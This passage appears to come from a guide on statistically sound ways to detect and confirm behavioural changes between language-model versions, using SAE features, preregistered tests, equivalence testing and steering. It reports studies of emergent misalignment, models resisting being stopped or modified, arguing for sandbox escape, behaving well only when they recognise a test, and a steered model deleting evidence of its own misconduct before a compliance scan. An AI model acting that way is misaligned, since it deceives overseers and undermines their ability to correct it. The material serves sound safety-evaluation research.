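Dwork and colleagues used pure noise to show how quickly the damage accumulates. They generated examples with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could truly be right more than 50% of the time. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout, the machine-learning term for a confirmation set. A simulated analyst selected the 500 variables most correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also had a large enough correlation in the same direction in the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but about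 50% on fresh data. Each check revealed very little about the holdout, but together the checks fitted the classifier to it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to slow this process. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout and reveals as little as possible:

1. The analyst submits a metric, and the algorithm computes its average on the training set and on the holdout.
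2. If the two averages are close, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the result holds up.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot find its exact value by trial and error. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. Here it prevents the analyst from learning the quirks of individual data points. The budget can grow roughly with the square of the number of examples in the holdout, and confirmed results do not count against it. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting and reported an accuracy within about 4 percentage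 points of the true value.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Even with 10,000 holdout examples, the researchers in that experiment used settings looser than their proof allows. Their formula for the required holdout size leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, answering 100 questions to within 5 points, while allowing ten failures, requires about 22,000 independent prompts. Writing 400 new prompts after each of ten failures would require only 4,000.

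*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a simpler variant that returns only yes or no and works for a wider range of hypotheses. A team can do this informally by having a colleague hold the confirmation set and report only whether each candidate passed. This limits what the team learns from each test but does not by itself provide the formal guarantee.

For most model comparisons, replacing the confirmation prompts works better. Reusable holdouts make more sense for data that a team cannot easily replace, such as transcripts of real incidents or answers that experts labelled by hand. In either case, the team should record every use of the set, including informal looks.

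### A loose search and a strict test

A safety team can also be too strict when it corrects for having searched. Standard corrections come from scientific publishing, where a false claim is usually considered worse than a missed one. In a safety search, a false lead may take someone an hour to check, while a missed change could let a harmful model reach the public. If preventing a miss is worth 1,000 hours of checking, any lead with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real is worth an hour.

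On one task in Hu and Tang's experiments, requiring each new instruction to pass a conventional significance test left two models 7.4 and 12.3 points behind the versions that simply accepted the best score, because the test rejected too many real improvements. Mistakes matter less in their setting than in a safety review, since a later round can replace an instruction adopted by mistake. But any search with little data involves the same trade-off between rejecting real improvements and accepting false ones.

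However, a team that follows every lead will soon run out of time, and people stop taking alerts seriously if most of them are false. Reporting an uncorrected finding as established also causes harm, because later work may depend on it.

A loose search followed by a strict test resolves much of this conflict. In the earlier example of a feature with an effect size of 0.25, the team could search 32,000 features with 400 prompts per version and keep the top 500. If almost nothing else has changed, a feature needs a *z* of only about 2.4 to be kept, so this one has an 87% chance. Nearly all of the others kept are false leads, but nobody needs to examine them by hand yet. The team then measures the same 500 features on 1,600 fresh prompts per version and applies a Bonferroni correction for 500 tests. The real feature, if kept, passes this test almost every time, and the expected number of false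 leads that pass is 0.05.

Testing all 32,000 features on all 2,000 prompts would have slightly more power, but it would not give an unbiased effect size or protect against choices made during the search. The extra work might be small for SAE features, but it is much larger for metrics that take a lot of compute or labour, such as those that need an LLM judge or a human reader.

The correction for 500 tests is valid only if the team fixes the list of tests, the direction of each expected change and the measurement method before it looks at the fresh data. It also helps to name results differently at each stage. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" when the search proposes it and "validated" only after it passes tests on separate data and against matched controls.

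The team should treat features that miss the list as untested, not as unchanged. In this example, a feature with a real change of moderate size has a 13% chance of missing the top 500, and one with a smaller change is more likely to miss it. For a sufficiently dangerous behaviour, the team can choose a few metrics in advance and test them on the fresh prompts, whatever their rank in the search.

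## Confirming the indicator on fresh data

After the search, a team has a short list of candidate indicators and a set of unused prompts. Before running those prompts, the team should write down how it will test each candidate and which results would count against that candidate. Otherwise, it can make almost any result look like a success by averaging differently, dropping unfavourable answers or moving the threshold.

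### The test plan

The plan should fix the metric, the expected direction of change, the prompts, the sample size, the threshold for success, the rules for excluding data, and the results that would count as failure. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) provide a template for experiments with language models in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They recommend defining the metric as a formula over valid outputs, naming the exact version of the dataset, and deciding in advance how to handle unusable answers, such as rerunning the prompt once and dropping the answer if it is still unusable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that the plan should record earlier pilot tests, because the final prompt may be the one that happened to produce the desired result. If an LLM judge scores the answers, the plan should also include the judge's version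 and prompt.

Suppose a team has found an SAE feature that seems to track flattery. Its plan might look like this:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | The update increased the activity of feature 20,417 on prompts that invite flattery |
| Metric | The feature's average activity over five answers to a prompt that invites flattery, minus the same average for a matched control prompt |
| Direction | Higher in the new version |
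| Prompts | 300 new scenarios, each with one inviting prompt and one control, written by a colleague who has not seen the search results |
| Settings | Two named checkpoints, the frozen SAE, the usual system prompt, temperature 1 |
| Smallest change that matters | 0.20 standard deviations (the search suggested 0.45) |
| Exclusions | Rerun an empty or cut-off answer once, then drop the scenario for both versions and report how many each version lost |
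| Confirmed | The 95% interval for the change lies entirely above 0 |
| Failed | The 95% interval lies entirely below 0.20 |
| Unclear | Any other result, or more than 5% of scenarios dropped |
| Number of tests | One. Any later analysis is exploratory |

The standard deviation here measures how much the change varies across scenarios. With 300 independent scenarios, the interval extends about 0.11 either side of the estimate. If the true change is 0.20, the team has a 93% chance of confirming it. If there is no change, the indicator has a 93% chance of clearly failing. A true change of 0.10 would be confirmed about 41% of the time and clearly fail equally often, so a team that cares about changes that small needs more scenarios.

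The "unclear" category removes the temptation to report a near miss as a success. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle intermediate values in arithmetic, set a threshold of 8.25 points for an accuracy gain, then measured 6.4 and reported the result as unclear. It also labelled every analysis by its status, such as "pre-registered", "exploratory" or "pilot", so readers can see how much of the evidence came from planned tests.

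A failed test still counts as a failure even if later analysis suggests a better hypothesis. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a search for signs that a model represents a choice before making it. The researchers froze their predictors and thresholds and ran the test once on 293 pairs of prompts. The test failed on three comparisons. Later analyses of other data suggested a more precise hypothesis, but the researchers treat it as untested until someone tests it in a new study on new data.

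### New prompts, new training runs and new models

Fresh data can mean new prompts for the same two versions, new versions trained by the same recipe, or models from another family.

Testing on new prompts shows whether a difference between two particular sets of weights extends beyond the prompts that first revealed it. In his study of drift, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on answers to 6,000 medical questions, using correct answers for one copy and subtly harmful answers for another. In a preliminary run, he compared the copies on seven kinds of behaviour. Their overall scores did not clearly differ, but two behaviours seemed to. The harmful copy was about 18 points less likely to decline resources or powers it did not need, a behaviour Kaplan tracks under the name self-interest, and about 16 points less likely to accept being stopped or modified. He then wrote new questions for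 both behaviours. The self-interest difference held up, although it shrank to 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17). The difference in accepting oversight shrank to less than 3 points and was not reliable.

This confirms that the harmful copy changed, but not that the same training recipe would cause the change again. The team needs new training runs to test that. When Kaplan retrained the harmful copy with a different seed, self-interest changed by 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 in the first run. Two runs are few, but a quirk of one run would be unlikely to recur at almost the same size.

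Testing an indicator on new prompts cannot replace testing it on new runs. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision. Both use a small random sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Drawing a new sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. More test questions would have shown which compressed model was better, but comparing the methods required compressing the model again with new samples.

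A team that tests several runs must also decide how many have to succeed. The plan in *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters, required a significant result in all nine training configurations. If each configuration had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the results were independent, all nine would succeed only 13% of the time.

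A claim about language models in general must be tested on new model families. Kaplan repeated the medical experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where the harmful copy did 31 points worse on self-interest than the correct copy. Risky financial advice had a similar effect on Llama (41 points) but a much smaller one on Qwen (6 points), and the Qwen effect disappeared when he excluded replies that took no position. The direction of the change generalised better than its size. An SAE feature cannot be carried over to another family because each dictionary is specific to the model it was trained on, so the team can only check whether the same search finds a similar feature. A failure in another family does not invalidate the result in the original one.

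Thomas and colleagues measured how often a false result carries over to a new model. They tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on tasks where they knew the right answer. In one task, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. A combination counted as producing a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. They then registered their plan and waited for the next eligible model, which was Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had produced false results on the previous model, but six of those seven did not produce them on Grok.

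Across 20 models, about 73% of the false results failed to carry over to the next release, so roughly a quarter would have passed a test on one new model. Developers can still use the idea by writing and dating their plan before the next version finishes training, so that nobody can have tuned the test to that version.

### A worked case: side effects of three interventions

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that proposes differences between two models and tests each one on held-out prompts. It works as follows:

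1. The researchers sort prompts into groups. Their Persona set has 135 ready-made groups, on traits such as agreeableness or the desire for power, with 1,000 statements in each. They ask the model whether it would say each statement. They also use 15 groups of TruthfulQA questions, which concern common misconceptions, and 50 groups of prompts from BOLD, which are unfinished sentences from Wikipedia.
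2. Both models answer the same prompts in free text.
3. The researchers divide each group's prompts into a set for proposing hypotheses and a set for testing them. All answers to one prompt stay in the same set.
4. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ.
5. A cheaper LLM acts as judge. It sees the hypothesis and one held-out prompt and answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well it matches the description of the original model.
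6. A one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of the scores, checks whether the original model's answers tend to score higher. The researchers control the false discovery rate at 0.05 within each prompt set.

Because the test is one-sided, a hypothesis must get the direction of the difference right to pass. On TruthfulQA, some hypotheses got it backwards and correctly failed, even though the judge could still tell the models apart.

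The number of judgments, *N*, determines how small a difference can pass. Pope and colleagues give an approximation for the smallest significant AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\min} \approx 0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

This is 0.72 for 80 judgments and 0.60 for 400 when *z* is set for the strictest threshold in a search of 135 hypotheses. The threshold loosens as more hypotheses pass, so these figures are upper limits. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents on average.

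#### Recovering a known change

The researchers first tested the pipeline on differences they had created. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or a narcissist, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran this comparison four times for each of 36 personas. To make the test harder, they ignored the group of prompts about the persona itself, which left 35 hypotheses per run.

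On average, 34.6 of the 35 passed. Another LLM then decided whether each hypothesis described the persona. It found at least one match in every run, and matches in 65% of the groups on average. The 65% figure is more informative, because a single false match is enough for a run to count. The LLM disagreed with one human rater on 17% of a sample of 60 hypotheses and with another on 23%. If it wrongly reported a match 10% of the time, and its errors were independent, more than 97% of runs would contain at least one false match.

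Roughly a third of the hypotheses passed without describing the persona. Pope and colleagues found that these usually described related but vaguer traits. So a hypothesis that passes has helped the judge tell the models apart, but it may not best describe what changed.

#### Three real interventions

The researchers next examined three modified models: Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning distillation), Llama-3-8B with ten new facts written directly into its weights (knowledge editing), and Llama-2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed across three runs of the pipeline.

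| Intervention | Judgments per hypothesis | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

On the Persona prompts, distillation had the most detectable effects even though it had the fewest judgments per hypothesis. But on BOLD, knowledge editing produced more validated hypotheses than distillation, perhaps because it had more judgments. The TruthfulQA counts are less reliable because the researchers sampled 20 to 100 answers to each question to get enough data, and the Mann–Whitney test treats these answers as independent.

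A fixed yes/no score can miss changes in behaviour, as the knowledge-editing result shows. The usual Persona score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a statement, and editing changed it by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. In free text, however, the edited model often turned questions about personality into clinical questionnaires. It also described entertainers as political figures linked to Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits had probably spilled over into unrelated answers.

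Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model was more willing to justify harm and deception. This finding would matter most to a safety team, but the examples they give for it are weaker. One hypothesis was that the edited model treated a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software safely) as imprisonment and more often argued for escape. Its AUC was 0.58 on held-out prompts from the same group and 0.49, no better than chance, on prompts from other groups. The questionnaire style had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.61 respectively.

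#### What the validation leaves open

The results depend on the choice of prompts. If the researchers had used only Persona prompts, they would have found no side effects of unlearning. On BOLD prompts, the model left sentences incomplete or got facts wrong more often after unlearning Harry Potter, although none of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The pipeline can also miss rare failures because it examines typical answers.

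The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the judge. With the main judge, an average of 29 knowledge-editing hypotheses per prompt set passed, compared with 14 and 17 for two other judges. For unlearning, the total across the three prompt sets fell from ten with the main judge to one or two with the others. The unlearning effect was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.64, so the other judges may have been too insensitive to detect it. But a team should not act on a finding this weak until a second judge or a human reader agrees.

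Many hypotheses also combine several differences. One distillation hypothesis was that the original model digressed, contradicted itself and sometimes endorsed harmful statements, while the distilled model reasoned step by step and stressed its ethical limits. A judge could identify the distilled model from the step-by-step reasoning alone, and the claim about harmful statements would pass without being tested. The researchers summarise recurring themes to make such findings easier to read, but they do not test the themes. A team can split an important hypothesis into separate claims and test each on new prompts.

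The three runs repeated the pipeline but not the training, so their close agreement shows only that the measurement is repeatable for these particular models. Editing in ten other facts might have different side effects.

### Calibrating a test before trusting a null result

A null result is only informative if the reader knows how large a change the test could have missed. Unlearning produced no validated hypotheses on 135 groups of Persona prompts, which Pope and colleagues take as a sign that it left values and personality largely unchanged. By their formula, 400 judgments give an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of about 0.62 at the strictest threshold. The test could easily have missed smaller differences, and it could also have missed a larger one that GPT-5 failed to put into words.

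Kaplan designed his drift study around this problem, adapting methods from his earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). His tests of self-interest and of accepting oversight each have 30 questions, with six paraphrases per question. An LLM classifier labels every reply as aligned or not. Drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned replies between two versions.

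He first calibrated the test by sampling every model twice as a null comparison. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

He then checked that the test responded to known changes. He varied the share of harmful answers in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He normally compared each copy with the one trained only on correct answers, which served as a placebo. The 12-point change described above came from this check.

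He had the classifier score the same replies again to find out how to improve precision. The classifier's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore help more than finding a better classifier.

Lastly, he calculated the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose replies varied more.

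### Equivalence testing

A p-value above 0.05 shows only that the test failed to detect a difference. To show that any difference is small, the team needs an equivalence test. It chooses a margin *m*, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, and tests two claims: that the true difference is −*m* or lower, and that it is +*m* or higher. If it can reject both at the 5% level, the difference is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. With Δ̂ as the measured difference and *SE* as its standard error, both tests succeed if

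$$-m < \hat{\Delta} - 1.645\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{\Delta} + 1.645\,SE < m$$

The 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the margin. It is 90% and not 95% because each side has its own test at the 5% level.

Kaplan used a band of 5 percentage points either side of zero. The table shows self-interest comparisons in which he had detected no drift.

| Comparison | Drift | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
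|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful data vs 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Yes |
| Same comparison, second training seed | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | Yes |
| Qwen with reasoning, correct medical advice vs unmodified | +1.1 | −1.4 to +3.7 | Yes |
| Qwen with reasoning, prudent financial advice vs unmodified | −0.3 | −4.5 to +3.6 | Yes |
| Qwen with reasoning, 100 harmful examples in the prompt vs 100 correct ones | +0.9 | −0.6 to +2.5 | Yes |
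| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful data vs 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | No |
| Llama, correct medical advice vs unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | No |
| Llama, prudent financial advice vs correct medical advice | −1.4 | −6.4 to +3.4 | No |

The first and last rows have almost the same measured drift, but only the first rules out a 5-point change, because the measurement is noisier for Llama than for Qwen. The drift in the comparison with 25% harmful data was probably real, since larger shares of harmful data produced steadily larger drifts. Reporting only "no significant change" for all eight rows would hide these differences.

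#### Choosing the margin

A team should choose the margin before the test, based on how large a change would matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its margin of 5 points by noting that the better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points apart. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. Testing several margins helps because the result can depend on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03.

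Kaplan had 5 points in mind when planning his experiments but acknowledges that he did not formally fix the band beforehand. His results are therefore better read as limits on the size of the drift than as proof of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) draws this distinction and calls such limits "exclusion bounds". In one of its comparisons, the estimate was only −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could not rule out a difference of 0.4, so the researchers treat the result as inconclusive. They also warn that small changes inside the bound could add up over repeated updates.

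A difference can be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so the researchers counted the scores as equivalent. This is common with large samples, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 paired trials, reports the narrowest margin its data support.

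#### How many prompts equivalence takes

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy while disagreeing on many individual questions. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions. Yet 9.1% of the questions went from right to wrong between the versions, and 8.5% went from wrong to right. The total disagreement, about 17.7%, determines how precisely a paired test can measure the difference. If *p* is the share of questions on which the models disagree, and the true difference is zero, Singh's formula for the number of questions is

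$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

For a margin of 2 points, this gives 2,730 questions. He intends that number to give an 80% chance of success, but it gives about 60%, because the result has to pass on both sides. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the number of questions to about 3,780. As with effect sizes, halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

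Few developers meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that the developers had not stated a margin in advance for any of them. He concludes that readers cannot check these claims, but not that the claims are false.

#### The same weights with reasoning switched off

An equivalence result holds only for the conditions of the test. Kaplan compared many of the Qwen copies with a copy measured on a different server. The unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and his intervals do not include this variation. If the servers shifted the first result in the table by 3 points, the true drift could be almost 6 points, which is outside the band. Running both versions on the same server avoids the problem.

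The reasoning setting made a far larger difference. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful data was only 1.2 points less aligned than the copy trained on correct answers. Turning reasoning off widened that gap to 30.4 points with the same weights.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
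| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The test missed the change in the setting where it was most precise. Part of the reason is a ceiling effect, because even the correct-advice copy was close to 100% aligned with reasoning on. Kaplan argues that this cannot explain a gap of 30 points. In a separate experiment, letting the model reason for 256 tokens reduced the drift from 21 points to 5 when 75% of the data was harmful.

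His exclusion rule may also have hidden some of the drift. The fine-tuned models often used up their token limit without answering, and he discarded those attempts and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% copy showed a drift of 4.4 points. A test plan should therefore specify what happens to unfinished answers, and the team should count them for each version.

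A team can catch some misleading null results by checking separately that the training had its intended effect. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of speech transcription, includes an audit to confirm that the extra context reached the system. Kaplan asked his models new medical questions, and the 75% copy gave harmful answers to 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. The 2% figure alone would have suggested that the harmful training had barely worked.

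A measure of power-seeking based on Qwen's activations also showed the change. At 75% harmful data, it had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. But the measure was not specific to harm, because training on correct advice alone also moved it, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. The measure could show that the null result for behaviour was incomplete, but interpreting it required a comparison with the copy trained on correct advice.

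## Testing whether the indicator plays a part in the behaviour

If the flattery feature in the earlier test plan passes its test on the 300 new scenarios, the team will know that the feature is more active in the new version on prompts that invite flattery, but not why. The feature might push the model towards flattery, or it might respond to flattering words that the model has already written. The update might also have changed something else that raises both the feature's activity and the amount of flattery. The team can't tell these explanations apart because it has only measured the feature, not altered it.

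Testing more prompts may not show whether an indicator plays a part in the behaviour. Guo and colleagues give the example of two features that always have the same activity, although the rest of the model uses only the second. A probe on the first feature predicts the output perfectly, but changing that feature doesn't affect the output. To find out which feature the model uses, researchers have to change one of them and check whether the output changes.

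### How a steering test works

A steering test has four steps:

1. Choose a direction in the model's activations. For an SAE feature, this is the direction that the SAE uses to write the feature back into the activations. Without an SAE, the team can subtract the model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt.
2. Set the strength.
3. Generate answers with and without steering, and measure both the behaviour and the coherence of the text.
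4. Repeat the test with control directions, which should have no special effect on the behaviour.

Steering changes the activation *h* at each token to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

where *d* is the direction, *n̄* is the typical length of the activations in that layer, and α is the strength. With α = 0.4, the added vector is 40% as long as a typical activation. A negative α suppresses the direction.

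The team must measure coherence because strong steering can turn answers into nonsense, which lowers the flattery rate. If 30% of answers are flattering and steering garbles 60% of all answers at random, the flattery rate falls to 12%, even if the direction has nothing to do with flattery. Dropping the garbled answers corrects the rate only if steering garbles flattering and unflattering answers equally often, so the team should report how many it dropped.

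Amplifying the direction in the old version shows whether it can produce the behaviour, and suppressing it in the new version shows whether the behaviour depends on it. A feature can pass one test and fail the other, as the "American exceptionalism" feature did. A related method, ablation, subtracts only what the feature contributes to each activation, so it cannot push the feature beyond its natural level, but it also has no effect on prompts where the feature is inactive.

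Control directions are necessary because steering strongly enough in any direction may disturb a model. One option is to steer with random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the candidate direction. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead made controls from pairs of neutral sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". If a team suppresses several directions at once, each control should contain the same number of directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this kind of control as mandatory in its experiments, because a model may store different features in overlapping directions.

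The number of controls also matters, for the same reason as in the lineup test. Beating all ten random controls gives a p-value of 1 in 11, or about 0.09, so a team that tests a single direction needs at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. The team should also tune the strength on separate prompts and tune the controls in the same way, since otherwise the candidate has more chances to produce a large effect.

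### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic then used steering to test the four features, such as "fake or suspicious content", that had become more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during tests of misbehaviour. If Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. The researchers added six more features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. They suppressed each of these 14 directions in turn on 100 synthetic honeypots.

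Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of the honeypots that it was being tested, and it never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these remarks less frequent. Suppressing some of them also made the model misbehave, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective directions but 1–5% or zero for most. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen features reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without any steering.

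In one honeypot, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. The unsteered Sonnet 4.5 refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it deleted the evidence. This suggests that recognising a test can influence the model even when it doesn't mention one. However, the steered model didn't reason about whether to delete the evidence, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

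The random features are good evidence that an arbitrary push of that size does not cause misbehaviour. But they are a fair control only for the ten SAE features, because the contrasting-prompt directions had different lengths. The 8–9% figure is probably too high, since it is the largest of 14 results. The researchers tuned the steering strengths ad hoc, looking for the largest visible effects that did not seriously degrade the model, and they excluded garbled transcripts. However, they used one strength for all ten features, which left less room to tune each result. They say such experiments need more systematic methods.

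A random control also cannot show that a direction represents only evaluation awareness. If one of the directions mixed awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, suppressing it would cause misbehaviour simply by weakening that tendency. Anthropic does not rule this out but considers it unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the examples that activate the features refer to good or bad behaviour.

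The effect depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Mentions of being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On research sabotage, a few percent means one or a few of 50 prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned a test in the first place, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The effect was stronger in an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5, and some directions made that checkpoint misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that later training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

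The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 longer conversations in which another AI plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. They had to use a lower suppression strength to keep the model coherent. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

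Steering shows what a direction can do to a model, which may differ from what it does without steering. Anthropic therefore sampled ten unsteered answers to each honeypot from the earlier checkpoint. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four original features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic measured this activity over both the prompts and the answers, so even this weak link might partly reflect the model's own words. The features probably play some part in ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation between answers has other causes.

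### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI searched for features that changed and then steered with them, on a much larger scale. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave more generally. For example, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

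They narrowed the search in stages:

1. They applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might invite misaligned answers. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned models.
2. They amplified each of the top 1,000 features in the original GPT-4o at a strength of 0.4.
3. They took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature they kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
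4. They selected the ten features that caused the most misalignment at those strengths.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

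The toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest increase in activity. None of the nine features that increased more was among the final ten, and six of the final ten ranked between 249th and 573rd. If the researchers had steered with only the 100 features that increased most, they would have found four of the final ten, although those four were the strongest. They did not steer with features ranked below 1,000, which may include other causes.

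The reported effects are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 44 prompts to select the features and to measure their effects. Suppressing the features in the fine-tuned models is a more independent test, because the researchers filtered the features by amplifying them in the original model. On a broader set of prompts, different features caused different kinds of misbehaviour. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while amplifying a sarcasm feature made it state more falsehoods.

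Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, it was common enough to measure, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that misaligned features were likely to be among those that changed most.

### Large changes with little effect

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models. They compared each model trained on harmful advice with a placebo copy trained on good advice in the same field. They picked candidates with labels such as "jailbreak persona" or "manipulation" from the 200 features that increased most in each field, and also considered features that decreased. They tested around 30 candidates per model.

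Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when amplified, and a candidate's rank by change did not correlate with the strength of its effect. The order of such a list is therefore little help in deciding which feature to trust. Change may still be useful for finding candidates, because the comparison included only features that had changed a lot.

The researchers drew their controls from the same lists of features that had increased most. In each of three models, they amplified 50 random features at several strengths and recorded each feature's highest misalignment rate among the strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. These rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the candidates. Both groups had changed substantially, so the difference must come from choosing features by their labels. The comparison slightly favours the candidates because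 the researchers tried extra strengths for promising ones, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Steering the strongest feature, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, caused misalignment in 62% of answers, whereas harmful fine-tuning had caused it in at most 35%. This doesn't show that fine-tuning works through that feature, because steering can push it far above its natural level. In two of the other models, the feature that caused the most misalignment could not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned versions.

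Anthropic looked for the internal causes of Claude Mythos Preview's misaligned actions in coding tasks. After a full course of post-training, it found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity had shifted and how strongly steering with that feature affected behaviour. The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training. A feature can therefore be equally active in two versions of the model and still contribute to a change in behaviour, because it now affects the rest of the model differently. A ranking by change in activity would miss such a feature. In some cases, the researchers learned more by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the misbehaviour.

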